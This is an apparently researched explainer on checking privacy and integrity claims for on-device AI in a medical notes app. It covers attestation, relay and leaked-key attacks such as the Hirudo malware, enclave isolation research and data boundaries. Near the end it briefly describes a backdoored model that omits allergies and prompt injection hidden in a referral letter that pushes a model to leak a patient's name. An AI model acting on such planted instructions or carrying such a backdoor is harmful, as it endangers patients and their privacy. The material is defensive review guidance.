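1. *Someone signed this hash and this challenge with the registered key.* This is close to certain, because nobody can practically forge the signature or guess a 32-byte challenge. It fails if the server accepts a challenge twice.
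2. *The key is in the secure hardware of a genuine phone.* An attacker with a leaked attestation key can certify a key that is really on a laptop. A mistake in the server's code can have the same effect. Black Hat's *Breaking Chains* (2025), a conference talk, reported several flaws in one system that verified Android attestations, including a systemic one in Google's open-source library for reading certificate chains.
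3. *That phone is the one the doctor is using.* An altered app can forward the server's challenge to a healthy phone elsewhere and return that phone's answer.
4. *The operating system is still intact.* Malware that gains system privileges after the phone has started doesn't change the recorded boot state, and it may be able to use the app's key.
5. *The genuine app computed the hash from the model files.* If the system is intact, the app identity in the certificate supports this. It fails if the developer made the manifest mistake, or if a library inside the app interferes.
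6. *The runtime loaded the bytes that the app hashed.* Someone may change the file between the check and the load, or the weights in memory afterwards.
7. *The model wrote this summary from the whole note.* If altered code cuts off the note, the hash and the signature are still correct, and only probes are likely to reveal the change.

Relaying is hard to rule out because every signed statement in it is true. Researchers at the French security company Quarkslab demonstrated a relay on Android by working inside the running app and redirecting the attestation request to an unmodified phone. They did not attack the secure hardware, extract a key or use a leaked one. A fresh challenge doesn't help, because the unmodified phone answers it in real time.

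The design above makes relaying harder because the attested key signs every summary, so the attacker has to keep the healthy phone available all day instead of using it once. The server can also look for a phone that attests on behalf of many accounts. Apple provides an estimate of how many keys an app has attested on one device in the past 30 days, which could expose a phone that serves dozens of altered apps, but an attacker who relays for a single doctor would probably escape notice.

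The protection the signature provides therefore depends on the attacker. If an intruder has replaced the model on the download server, the genuine app will report the wrong hash, and the publisher will learn which phones received the file. A repackaged app on an ordinary phone also fails, unless it relays its requests or has a leaked key. Against malware with system privileges or a determined phone owner, the signature mainly makes an attack harder. It does not protect against a dishonest publisher who runs the server and approves whatever model it likes. A hospital worried about this could run the server itself and keep its own list of approved hashes.

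### The leaked key in the Hirudo malware

In *Hirudo* (14 October 2026), the security company ThreatFabric describes Android malware that removes a genuine banking app and installs an altered copy in its place. Its operators had prepared copies of eight Indonesian apps from seven banks. Each copy keeps the original's name and version number but is signed with a publicly available test key. Android rejects such a copy as an update, so the malware has to uninstall the genuine app first, and the victim can interrupt the uninstallation.

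Once installed, the copy returns false results to the bank's own security checks. Talsec's *[Alert] Hirudo*, a summary by a company that sells protection against such attacks, describes how. When the app inspects its signing certificate, it receives the bank's genuine one. The copy sends Play Integrity requests to a server run by the criminals, which returns a verdict for the app to accept. It also re-signs key attestation certificates with a leaked keybox, the package of attestation keys and certificates that a manufacturer installs on phones at the factory.

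Promon, another company that sells app protection, found the same malware, Hirudo, by accident. Promon's Adolphi (2026) wrote on 2 November in *Watching the apps we protect* that a side project for tracking protected apps had led researchers to the malware and to a leaked Android attestation keybox. Promon reported the leak to Google and recreated the attack to test its own product.

Google responds to such leaks by revoking the certificates, and Talsec notes that those in Hirudo's keybox were already on Google's revocation list. A bank server that checks the list would therefore reject the forged attestations. The operators presumably expected some servers not to check it, or some apps to make the decision on the phone. A verdict made up by the criminals would likewise fool only an app that judges it on the phone, since a server would find that the token didn't come from Google. If the criminals'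 server obtained a real token from a healthy phone, the bank's server would be dealing with a relay attack.

Leaks like this are possible because of how manufacturers used to install the keys. Barnes and Willden (2019), of Google's Android security team, explained that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key from Google during manufacturing. Many phones share each key, so that nobody can use it to track one owner. Android's compatibility rules suggest batches of 100,000. Anyone with a leaked key can therefore impersonate any phone in the batch, and revoking the key also prevents honest owners from using attestation.

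Under Google's policy, leaked keys always qualify for revocation. Google usually revokes them within several days of discovering the leak, though the timing depends partly on how many phones are affected. Attackers may have used a key for much longer before Google discovers the leak. Licel claims in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) that it sees abused keyboxes two months earlier on average. Licel sells that information, so its figure needs independent support, but it doesn't contradict Google's, which is measured only from discovery.

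A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes leaked keys as a poor fit for large malware campaigns, such as those using altered banking apps. Hirudo is only a partial counterexample because its keybox was already useless against any server that checks for revocation.

Phones that launch with Android 16 no longer have factory keys. They obtain attestation certificates over the network through Remote Key Provisioning, and Google can revoke one phone's certificate without affecting other phones. Google states that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older method. A publisher could refuse factory keys, but that would lock out many doctors with older phones that still work well.

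### Tests of the server's decision

A reviewer of the notes app needs a test account, an unmodified phone, a spare phone with an unlocked bootloader and access to the server's log. The reviewer should first check that the server accepts the unmodified phone, because a server that refuses everyone would also pass every test below.

| Test | What the reviewer does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed challenge | Records a successful exchange and sends it again. Also answers an expired challenge and one issued to another phone | The server refuses all three, although the signatures are valid |
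| Altered app | Changes one word on a screen of the app, signs this copy with a different key and installs it on the unmodified phone | The server refuses because the signing certificate is wrong |
| Unlocked bootloader | Runs the genuine app on the spare phone | The server refuses because of the boot state |
| Revoked certificate | Adds the test phone's certificate to a copy of Google's revocation list on a test server | The server refuses to register the phone and stops renewing permits that it issued earlier |
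| Decision on the phone | Lets the server refuse, then changes the refusal to an approval before it reaches the app | The app still has no valid permit, and the record system rejects its summaries |
| Unapproved model | Changes one byte of the model in a test build without the load-time check | The app reports a different hash, and the server refuses |

Each test should introduce only one fault. If the reviewer runs the altered app on the unlocked phone, the server may refuse it because of the bootloader and never check the app's identity. The log has to show the reason for each refusal. To test the unapproved model, the reviewer also has to register the test build's signing certificate on the test server, or the server will refuse the app before it checks the hash.

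The revocation test doesn't require a leaked key. Google publishes the format of its list, which identifies each certificate by serial number, so a test server can use a modified copy. The reviewer should also cut the server's connection to the real list. It is reasonable for the server to then use a recent saved copy, since Google specifies how long servers may keep one. A server that skips the check when it can't reach the list would accept Hirudo's keybox during any network fault that blocks access to it.

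Changing a refusal into an approval is the most revealing test of the whole design. If summaries reach the record system after the reviewer makes this change, the decision was made on the phone, and the cryptography before it made no difference.

iPhones need a slightly different set. They have no bootloader that the owner can officially unlock, so the reviewer would use a jailbroken phone instead. App Attest may still succeed there, and the reviewer should record the outcome without treating a success as a fault in the server. For the replay test, the reviewer also sends an assertion with an old counter value, which the server must refuse.

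### Apps that promise to work offline

The notes app can work without a connection until its permit expires, but the server gets no new information about the phone in the meantime. A longer permit therefore lets a mistake last longer. With a 14-day permit, if a doctor renews on Monday and the publisher withdraws the model on Tuesday, the doctor can keep using it for another 13 days. Shorter permits help much less with leaked keys than with withdrawn models, because delays in revocation add to the time. If attackers use a leaked key for 60 days before Google revokes it, and renew their permit on the last of those days, they keep access for up to 74 days. A one-day permit would reduce this to 61 days, but the app would stop working after the first day of a week's visit to a remote clinic.

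The app also needs a trustworthy clock, since anyone can extend an expired permit by setting the phone's date back. It can store the latest time received from the server and refuse to run if the phone's clock is behind it. An attacker with system privileges can get around this too, but when a summary arrives, the record system can apply its own clock, which the attacker doesn't control.

When a permit expires, the app could still write summaries for the doctor to read, but label them as unverified and keep them out of the patient's file until the next successful check. That way, the app still works offline for the doctor, as promised.

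Attestation can also work between two phones without the internet. Auditor, an app from the makers of GrapheneOS (an independent, security-focused version of Android), lets one phone check another by exchanging QR codes. A clinic could use the same approach to check model hashes. The checking phone would need reasonably recent copies of the revocation list and the approved hashes.

### Phones with other operating systems

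Attestation can also lock out people who have done nothing wrong. *Google's new remote attestation scheme* (Doctorow, 2026) criticises reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, an experimental Google system that will let companies block users of independent versions of Android. Many people choose these versions to protect their privacy and avoid trackers and advertisements. Doctorow, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, sees the scheme as part of Google's effort to lock users into its own products.

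The objection is a strong one for the notes app. A doctor who has replaced the phone's operating system to avoid trackers is likely to want a summariser that keeps data on the phone. The security argument for excluding that doctor is also weaker than it looks, because Play Integrity's device label doesn't require recent security updates. A certified phone that hasn't had a security update in years can qualify, while a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS doesn't.

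Defenders of attestation can answer that a server can't verify an unknown operating system. A modified system could report any app identity, and the model hash it reported would then be unreliable too. This is a good reason to refuse phones with unlocked bootloaders, but it doesn't justify refusing every system that Google hasn't certified.

Android key attestation lets the publisher distinguish between alternative operating systems. On some phones, the owner can install another system and lock the bootloader again. The certificate then identifies the key that verified the system, and Google's root still confirms that the hardware is genuine. The publisher can add the keys of independent systems it trusts, such as those GrapheneOS publishes, to its list of accepted keys. Play Integrity doesn't let the publisher choose which systems to trust, because Google awards the labels.

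The publisher has to assess each additional system it accepts and follow that system's updates, so a small company may prefer to rely on Google's verdict. It could still let everyone else use the summariser without a permit, on the same terms as a doctor who has been offline too long.

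## Checking claims of secure enclave use

Suppose the store page for the notes app says "Our AI uses a secure enclave". A doctor would probably take this to mean that someone who hacks the phone can't read a patient's note while the model summarises it. Key attestation can confirm only that the app has a key in secure hardware. The sentence on the store page could express any of four claims:

1. *Key.* The app uses a key that is in secure hardware and can't be copied out.
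2. *Decryption.* The model file is encrypted, and the phone decrypts it only inside a hardware-isolated environment.
3. *Inference.* The model's computation, known as inference, runs inside that environment.
4. *User data.* The notes and summaries stay inside it too.

The first claim can be true when the other three are false. For example, the notes app could download an encrypted model, create a key pair in the Secure Enclave and use the pair to lock a second key, which decrypts the model. Apps normally use a second key for this because the Secure Enclave doesn't offer them the kind that encrypts large files. When the doctor opens the app, it unlocks the second key, decrypts 2.58 GB of weights into its ordinary memory and runs the model there. Malware with system privileges can then read the weights, the note, the summary and the second key. The app still uses a secure enclave in a narrow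 sense, because the private key never leaves the Secure Enclave.

Large companies also blur these differences. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* tells users that the company protects data for proactive features with "Private Compute Core, Private AI Compute, or protected KVM". Private Compute Core is a part of Android that software keeps separate from other apps, Private AI Compute is a cloud service, and protected KVM isolates virtual machines on the phone. Because of the "or", readers can't tell which one protects a particular piece of data, or even whether the data stays on the phone.

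### What an app may run in each environment

Apple writes and signs all the software that runs in the Secure Enclave. An ordinary app can create keys there and have the processor use them, but it can't add its own code, so it can't run a language model there.

Android apps create keys through a system service called Keystore. Most phones hold the keys in TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the phone into a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The manufacturer decides which programs run in the secure world. Some phones also have StrongBox, which keeps keys in a separate security chip. In Google's *Android Ready SE*, the chip supplier NXP describes StrongBox with its chips as a "self-contained environment" for services and authentication tasks.

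A protected virtual machine has room for much larger programs. A small piece of software called a hypervisor, which has more control over memory than Android does, stops Android from reading the machine's memory. This isolation is meant to hold even if an attacker takes over the core of Android (Patil and Ang, 2023, *Virtual Machine as a core Android Primitive*). The most privileged part of Google's hypervisor, pKVM, has roughly 10,000 lines of code, against 20 million in the Linux kernel, so attackers have far less code to search for flaws. Google reports that pKVM has been certified at Level 5, the highest level of the SESIP security scheme. The certificate covers the hypervisor but not the software running inside the virtual machines.

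The notes app can't create a protected virtual machine. According to Android Open Source Project's *Security*, only apps signed with the platform key, which the phone's manufacturer controls, can request permission to do so. The bootloader also accepts only images signed by Google or the device vendor. Some phones may not offer protected virtual machines. Android Authority reported that chips launching with Android 15 must support the virtualisation framework, but that support for protected machines was optional in the requirements it saw.

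| Environment | What an ordinary app can do | Could the notes app run its own model there? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Enclave | Create and use keys | No |
| Android Keystore | Create and use keys, usually in TrustZone | No |
| StrongBox | Ask for a key to be created in the security chip | No |
| TrustZone's secure world | Use services that the manufacturer provides | Only if the manufacturer signs and installs the program |
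| Protected virtual machine | Use services that a privileged app provides | Only through Google, the manufacturer or a privileged app |

A reviewer can therefore settle many claims before testing anything, by asking the publisher which component runs the model. If the publisher answers "the Secure Enclave" or "StrongBox", the claim that inference runs there is false. If the publisher names a service from Google or the manufacturer, the reviewer can look for that company's documentation. An ordinary app that supplies its own model and runtime runs them in ordinary memory.

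### Where the key is

The app's source code shows where the developer meant to put the key. On an iPhone, the reviewer looks for the option that creates a key in the Secure Enclave. On Android, the reviewer looks for a Keystore key and perhaps a request for StrongBox. If a phone has no StrongBox, the request fails, and many apps then create a less protected key without telling the user. The code can reveal this fallback, and the reviewer should run the app on such a phone to see which kind of key it creates.

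Android can also report a key's security level to the app, but on a rooted phone someone can change the reported value before the app receives it.

If the reviewer can export the private key, the claim is false, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the key is in secure hardware. Keystore blocks apps from exporting keys even when it stores them in software. Copying the app's files to a second phone has the same weakness. The second phone can't open the notes whether the key is in hardware or software, because the key isn't among the copied files.

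On Android, the best evidence is an attestation certificate signed by secure hardware, once a server has validated its certificate chain. This evidence has two limits that matter for the notes app.

- Android issues these certificates for key pairs. The key that actually encrypts the notes is probably a symmetric key, which uses the same secret to encrypt and decrypt, and it gets no certificate. The reviewer has to trace in the code how the attested key protects the one that encrypts the notes. Otherwise, a publisher could show a perfect certificate for a key that protects nothing.
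- The certificate also records the key's origin. A publisher can generate a key on its own server and import it into the phone's secure hardware. The security level will be correct, but a copy may still be on the server. For the claim that nobody can copy the key, the reviewer should require a key generated in the hardware.

iPhones offer less. Apple certifies the key that an app creates for App Attest, but gives ordinary apps no similar certificate for their other keys in the Secure Enclave. The app could use its App Attest key to sign a statement about the key that protects the notes. That would be good evidence that the genuine app made the statement, but the statement itself would still be the app's own report. For a stronger conclusion, the reviewer needs the source code and evidence that the released app was built from it.

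### Where the weights and the notes are

Finding that a model file is encrypted reveals little about where decryption happens. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML let developers ship encrypted models, which the phone decrypts in its memory when inference starts. Sun and colleagues' memory searches worked even on models with three layers of encryption.

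A reviewer can test the claim that an app decrypts its model only inside the secure enclave by searching ordinary memory for the decrypted weights. The publisher supplies the decrypted model, and the reviewer picks distinctive stretches of weights from several layers, then searches for them while the app writes a summary on a rooted test phone. One match refutes the claim. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the weights in memory may no longer match the file. The reviewer should therefore repeat the search on a test build that deliberately decrypts the model in ordinary memory. If that search also finds nothing, the first result doesn't support the claim.

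To find out where inference runs, the reviewer can watch the app's processes. If the runtime library is active in the app and the app's memory grows by about the size of the model, the model is running in ordinary memory. If neither happens, the model is running elsewhere, but that could be an isolated environment, an ordinary system service such as AICore, or a server.

A reviewer can test the claim about user data by typing a note that contains marker data, a unique and easily recognised phrase, and searching the app's memory for it. The claim fails because the app has to hold the phrase in memory to display the note, even if the model is isolated. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a research system that runs language models in TrustZone, acknowledges that a compromised operating system can still steal or change an ordinary app's input and output. A publisher could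 honestly make a narrower claim, for instance that the model's working memory is isolated or that stored notes can be decrypted only inside the secure environment.

Nobody can search inside these environments, because they are designed to keep outsiders out. On a normally protected iPhone, outside testers can't search an app's ordinary memory either. Tests like these can disprove a claim, but confirming one requires reviewing the architecture and source code and obtaining hardware-signed evidence.

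Protected virtual machines can provide signed evidence about software as well as keys. As the machine starts, each stage measures the next one and certifies the result, so a verifier can compare the measurements with those of code that a reviewer has read and built. The same measurements protect the machine's data. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022) explains that each machine's secret key depends on the measurements of its software and on a secret in the device. Altered software gets a different key and can't open the old data. None of this holds on a phone with an unlocked bootloader, because its owner can replace the hypervisor, so the verifier also has to check the boot state.

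FlexServe goes further by signing each answer. The signed proof contains hashes of the request and the response, so a hospital's server can detect whether someone altered a summary afterwards. If the server has a copy of the original request, it can also detect whether someone cut a note short before the model received it. The proof identifies the model by a number in the request, so the server still has to trust FlexServe to load the right weights for that number. Adding a hash of the weights to the proof would make this easier to check.

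| Claim | What can refute it | What hardware can sign in its favour | What an outside tester can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Code that stores the key in a file; a successful export | On Android, a certificate with the key's security level and origin; on iPhones, a certificate for the App Attest key only | Copies made before an import; where an iPhone app's other keys really are |
| Decryption | Known weights in ordinary memory | Measurements of the isolated software, for comparison with reviewed code | The contents of isolated memory |
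| Inference | The runtime at work inside the ordinary app | The same measurements; a signed proof for each answer | Which code ran, if the environment provides no measurements |
| User data | Marker data in ordinary memory or storage | Measurements of the code that handles data inside | What happened to the data after it left the environment |

### Android's on-device AI seal

On 7 October 2026, Google announced Android on-device AI seal (AISeal), a system that could eventually support all but the first of these claims for some features. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault for AI services that handle personal data. AISeal is a protected virtual machine on the phone's main processor. Google calls it an enclave, but it has little in common with Apple's Secure Enclave.

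AISeal is meant for assistants that draw on a person's emails, messages and calendar at once. An index of all that information would be valuable to attackers, so Google wants to keep it where a compromised Android system can't read it. The vault can hold three kinds of service.

- *Protected databases* store and index personal information in encrypted form. AISeal currently uses AppSearch, Android's search library, as its example, but manufacturers can use their own databases.
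- *Inference* would let a model run next to the data. Ang and Jiang describe this as "designed to execute foundation models locally via future integrations with AICore", the service that runs Gemini Nano.
- *Agents* would combine the database and the model to carry out tasks.

In Google's example, an assistant looks up appointments in the database and has the model summarise the day, all inside the vault. Outbound controls are designed to let only the final answer return to Android.

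As announced, AISeal supports claims about stored data but not yet about inference. Until the AICore integration arrives, Gemini Nano can summarise an appointment only if the appointment leaves the vault. A publisher that advertises isolated inference through AISeal should be able to name the Android and AICore versions that provide it and the phones that have them. Code in a public repository isn't enough, because it doesn't show what phones on sale can do. Google's Android source, for example, already listed a folder of AISeal tests by June.

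The outbound controls deserve the closest review. A control can restrict which component sends an answer and where it goes, but it can't easily detect when an answer contains more than it should. If someone asks when their next appointment is, "Tuesday at ten" is enough, while "Tuesday at ten, with the oncologist" also reveals a possible illness. A reviewer could plant marker data in the database and ask questions that don't require it. If the marker appears in an answer, the controls have let through more than was needed to answer the question.

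Several services share one vault to save memory and battery. The hypervisor separates the vault from Android, but it doesn't separate programs inside the same virtual machine from each other. That separation depends on AISeal's internal access controls, so a reviewer has to examine them too. The vault also protects only its own copies of data. An email that the assistant has indexed is presumably still in the mail app, where malware with system privileges can read it.

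The notes app can't benefit from AISeal on its own because it can't create a protected virtual machine. Google or the phone's manufacturer would have to offer it a service that runs inside one. Even then, the doctor would type the note and read the summary in the ordinary app, outside the virtual machine.

### Why a whole model is hard to isolate

Developers designed secure hardware for small jobs such as storing keys and checking fingerprints, but a language model needs gigabytes of memory and a fast AI chip. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how a model runs in TrustZone without special preparation. They used Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and a 512-token prompt.

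The model needed 8.4 GB of memory, and phones rarely have more than 24 GB. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps. Allocating it only when needed is slow because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, and each must be a continuous block of physical memory. The phone first has to move other apps' data, which took up to 4.2 seconds. With decryption, loading and other preparation, the total delay was 11.6 seconds.

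The computation itself then took 164 seconds, because the secure world couldn't use the AI chip. Phones usually assign that chip to the normal world, where many apps share it. On the test hardware, its driver (the software that controls it) had about 60,000 lines of code, while the secure world's entire operating system had 17,000. Moving the driver inside would have multiplied the code that everyone has to trust. Switching between two drivers would have taken 32 milliseconds each time.

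TZ-LLM reduces both delays. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can load and decrypt later layers while it computes earlier ones. TZ-LLM also moves only the part of the AI chip's driver that starts and finishes jobs, about 1,000 lines, into the secure world. The ordinary driver still schedules jobs but can't read the secure jobs' data.

FlexServe, from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, instead uses a small hypervisor to hide individual pages of memory from Android, so the pages don't have to be next to each other. Android can still allocate these pages and request their return, but it can't read them. Reserving 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block.

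Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected this kind of hypervisor protection. In their tests, it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst whenever it was on. Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown, 2.46%, but their system turns the protection off when no model is in use and checks the hypervisor's hash before turning it back on. Speed is therefore no longer an objection for phones that use their models only occasionally.

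Both teams used development boards with 16 GB of memory and AI chips capable of 6 trillion operations per second. They compared their systems with unprotected inference and with a simple TrustZone design that uses only the main processor. The FlexServe team also tested an improved TrustZone design that uses the AI chip and overlaps steps.

| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Orange Pi 5 Plus | NanoPC-T6 |
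| Models, with 8-bit weights | TinyLlama 1.1B, Qwen2.5 3B, Phi-3 3.8B, Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 8B |
| First token, against the simple TrustZone design | 76.1% to 90.9% less waiting | 7.15 times faster on average, without cached weights |
| First token, against the improved TrustZone design | Not part of the comparison | 1.85 times faster on average, without cached weights |
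| First token, against unprotected inference that also loads weights from storage | 5.2% to 28.3% more waiting | Not among the headline results |
| Later tokens, against unprotected inference | 1.3% to 4.9% slower | 0.57% to 6.29% slower |
| Effect on other apps | Benchmark scores up to 6.7% lower while the model reads the prompt | Performance 2.8% lower on average |

Reported performance depends heavily on the baseline. Wu and colleagues report that FlexServe has an average speedup of 10.05 over the simple design. That number matches the mean of three results: 7.15 without cached weights, 8.84 with them, and 14.15 for tasks that use several models in turn. All three compare FlexServe with a design that would be impractical on a phone. TZ-LLM also looks less efficient when compared with an unprotected model that is already in memory. For short chat prompts, Wang and colleagues report an overhead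 of 2.5 to 3.7 times, because TZ-LLM still has to load weights. For longer prompts, the overhead was 8.1% to 21.2%.

The results show that isolating a whole model needn't make it much slower once it starts generating text, but they don't establish that FlexServe is faster than TZ-LLM. Wu and colleagues compared FlexServe with their own improved design, which only resembles TZ-LLM. Development boards also lack a phone's limits on heat and battery. The software for AI chips is another obstacle, because the vendor's closed software didn't let Wu and colleagues add their own optimisations. They relied instead on a community project that had worked out how the chip operates.

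The two systems also protect different things. Wang and colleagues aim to stop the phone's owner, or malware, from stealing a company's model. Wu and colleagues also aim to protect user data, but their system can protect a prompt from start to finish only if it comes from another program in the secure world. Neither system defends against physical attacks or side channels (clues such as timing and memory use). For example, TZ-LLM reveals the sizes of the model's parts and how long each job takes.

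Newer hardware may make isolation easier. In a demonstration on virtual Android devices, Islet runs a question-answering model entirely inside a "realm", an isolated area provided by Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, and uses attestation before delivering the model. Wang and colleagues noted that mobile devices didn't yet have hardware for this kind of confidential virtual machine. App developers currently have no widely adopted way to run ordinary models in isolation, as Huang and colleagues conclude.

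### What partial isolation leaves exposed

Many researchers have tried to avoid the slowdown by isolating only part of the model. DarkneTZ keeps the layers most likely to reveal private information in the secure world and runs the rest outside it. TensorShield isolates smaller pieces and runs up to 25 times faster than earlier isolated systems, according to Huang and colleagues.

The claim "parts of our model run in secure hardware" can be true even if almost all of the model runs outside it. NNSplitter, one surveyed system, keeps 0.002% of a model's weights in secure hardware. Without those weights, the model's accuracy drops to 10%, so a stolen copy is almost useless. For a 2.58 GB model file, the same share would be about 52 KB. Nearly all the computation on a patient's note would still take place in ordinary memory, where malware with system privileges could read the note.

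A model's weights may be exposed even when an app uses a secure enclave. Some systems scramble the weights before sending them to a fast but unprotected chip, then correct the results in the secure world. An attack called ArrowMatch can recover these private weights because developers usually start from a public model. If we picture each group of weights as an arrow, some forms of scrambling leave its direction close to that of the matching arrow in the public model, so the attacker can compare directions to find out which group is which. ArrowCloak, a defence by the same researchers, randomises the directions, but restoring the results in the secure world then takes 40.7% of the running time.

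User data needs separate protection, because a design that hides the model's weights doesn't necessarily hide the user's note. When the model's first layers run outside the secure world, they receive the note itself in numerical form. When later layers run outside, they receive values computed from the note, which may still reveal its contents. Some designs disguise these values before they leave the secure world. Slalom, which Nayan and colleagues describe, masks the input to the exposed layers with random numbers.

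A reviewer should ask for a diagram that shows which layers run where, what passes between them and in what form. The reviewer can then search ordinary memory for the exposed layers' weights and for the values computed from a known test note. If the publisher says that the data is masked, the reviewer can quickly check by running the same note twice. Identical values in both runs would suggest that the mask isn't random.

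### Isolation also protects a bad model

Running a model in a hardware-isolated environment doesn't show that the model is sound. If a supplier has planted a backdoor that makes the model omit penicillin allergies, isolation will protect the backdoor from interference just as it would protect a sound model, and will make the backdoor harder to find. Patil and Ang describe isolated virtual machines as "invisible to Android", so security software and independent researchers can't look inside them either.

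The problem is worse when a design aims to keep the model secret from the phone's owner, as TZ-LLM does. To prevent theft, TZ-LLM encrypts the weights in storage and makes them readable only in the secure world. A hospital therefore loses some of the best evidence about the model's integrity, because it can't compare the weights with an approved copy or inspect the model for an added trigger detector.

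Google or the manufacturer has to sign the software before anyone can put a model in the isolated environment, which keeps out most criminals. But a signer can still approve a corrupted model. Signing requirements narrow the group that the hospital has to trust to a few large companies, without giving the hospital a way to check their work.

Some checks remain possible when a model is isolated. A protected virtual machine gets its virtual network card from Android, so a tester can see whether it sends data, although encryption may hide the content. The publisher can still run behavioural probes from outside. Most usefully, the environment could sign a hash of the decrypted weights and the measurements of its code. The publisher could then give an independent laboratory the same weights and source code under a confidentiality agreement, and the hospital could confirm that its phones run exactly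 what the laboratory examined. Without some such arrangement, a hospital that buys an isolated model has to trust the publisher's description of its contents.

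## What counts as data leaving the boundary

If the notes app sends each finished summary to the hospital's record system, its publisher can't truthfully promise that "nothing leaves the phone". But the hospital wants that transfer, so it isn't a leak. To distinguish leaks from intended transfers, the publisher has to write down in advance where each kind of data may go.

### Drawing the boundary

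A data boundary that a tester can use names the feature, the types of data involved, the components that may handle each type, the recipients that may get it, and how long they may keep it. For the summarising feature, the publisher could write this:

| Data | Components on the phone | Recipients off the phone | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated audio | The app and its speech model | None | Until the app has transcribed it |
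| Note | The app and its private storage | None | Until the doctor deletes it |
| Prompt | The app and its runtime | None | Until the summary is finished |
| Summary | The app and its private storage | The hospital's record system | 30 days on the phone; the hospital's own rules after that |
| Embeddings of old notes | The app's search index | None | Until the doctor deletes the note |
| Model hash, version and error counts | The app | The publisher's server | 90 days |

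An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The app could compare embeddings to find old notes that resemble a new one. Embeddings and similar by-products need their own rows. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) treats embeddings, summaries and inferred facts as private data.

Any data flow that isn't in the table is a boundary violation, even if it is small or accidental. The rules apply to each feature separately, because a doctor who taps "share" wants a colleague to receive the note, while a doctor who taps "summarise" doesn't.

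A transfer can be lawful and still violate the data boundary. If the privacy policy lists a crash-reporting company, sending it a patient's note may be legal and may pass OWASP's tests for undeclared data. It is still a violation because the table doesn't allow the note to be sent to anyone. If a court orders the hospital to hand over a patient's file, the hospital discloses private data, but the app has stayed within its boundary.

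Ordinary network use isn't a violation either. When the app downloads a model, the server receives the phone's network address and the time of the request, but nothing about a patient. However, a request that depends on the note reveals something about the patient, for example if the app fetches a cardiology model as soon as a doctor dictates a heart case.

An app can also collect too much data without sending any of it. Suppose the summariser reads every note on the phone and the doctor's calendar to summarise one consultation. This is over-collection, not a boundary violation, as long as the data stays in the permitted components. If the app copied the same data to a shared folder, that would be a violation even though the data never left the phone. Chung and Badhe give the similar example of a meeting assistant that combines calendar entries, emails and drafts on the device. They point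 out that other people may have access to what it stores, including someone who shares the phone, an employer who manages it, or a court. The publisher needs a separate rule for over-collection that covers which sources the feature may read.

### Six hard cases

Publishers word their promises differently, and the same transfer can break one wording and leave another intact.

| Case | "Your notes never leave the phone" | "The AI runs on your phone" | "Only you can read your notes" |
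|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends an embedding without the text | Broken | Kept | Broken if the recipient can recover the text |
| A crash report contains the prompt | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| The phone saves a summary to a cloud backup | Broken | Kept | Kept if only the doctor has the key |
| The model writes a web search query | Broken if the query reveals anything from the note | Kept | Broken on the same condition |
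| The app passes the note to another app | Kept until the other app sends it on | Kept | Broken if the other app's publisher can read it |
| The app sends the note to a cloud model with the doctor's consent | Broken | Broken | Broken for an ordinary cloud model |

Sending an embedding of a note off the phone can expose the note's text. Researchers have recovered text from embeddings, and Chung and Badhe cite a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*. A publisher that sends only the embedding could truthfully say "We never send the text of your notes," but that wording would mislead users.

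Sending the prompt to a crash-reporting company in a crash report breaks the promise about where the note goes, even though the developer probably never meant to collect the prompt. It also breaks the retention rule, because the app should have discarded the prompt once the summary was finished, and the company may keep it for months.

In a cloud backup, the operating system copies the file, so "your notes never leave the phone" can be false even when "our app doesn't upload your notes" is true. A summary contains much of the note and should count as part of it, so sending the summary to the hospital also makes the first claim false, and the publisher should add "except to your hospital's records". If the backup is end-to-end encrypted, the backup company can't read it, but a doctor who deletes a summary from the phone may still leave a copy in last week's backup. Chung and Badhe include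 backups among the places an auditor has to check after a deletion.

A search query can carry patient data out of the app. If a new version let the model look up drug interactions online, the model might search for "antibiotic for pregnant 17-year-old allergic to penicillin". This query contains no name, but it reveals a lot about one patient, and the search company also sees where it came from. The developer can't review these queries in advance because the model writes them. An attacker might also influence them, for instance by hiding text in a referral letter that tells the model to include the patient's name. Encryption wouldn't help, because it can't stop an assistant from misusing access it already has (Scientific American, *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*). It would be safer to send only drug names from a fixed list or to ship the interaction database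 with the app.

*Another app.* When two apps exchange data, users may not realise who else receives it. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) reported that Siri sent dictated WhatsApp messages to Apple's servers even when the task didn't require it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Apple called this expected behaviour for apps that connect to Siri this way, and says it doesn't store the transcript unless the user has opted in. Magid's slides for the Black Hat security conference list different servers for Siri's messages and for Apple's Writing Tools, so two similar requests on one phone could get different privacy protections. The study predates the Siri that Apple announced in 2026, but the notes app would face the same problem if it accepted dictation through an assistant.

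Consent to cloud fallback can make a cloud model a permitted recipient, but it doesn't make the claim that "the AI runs on your phone" true. In a medical app, it is also unclear whose consent counts, since the doctor taps the button but the note is about the patient.

### How cloud fallback gets into an app

Cloud fallback means sending a request to a remote model when the local one is unavailable or inadequate. A developer can add it almost by accident. For example, the PREFER_ON_DEVICE setting in Google's Firebase toolkit uses the cloud if the phone doesn't have Gemini Nano (Android Developers Blog, 2026). The same notes app could then keep a note on a new Pixel but send it to Google from an older phone, and a tester who had only the Pixel wouldn't see the difference.

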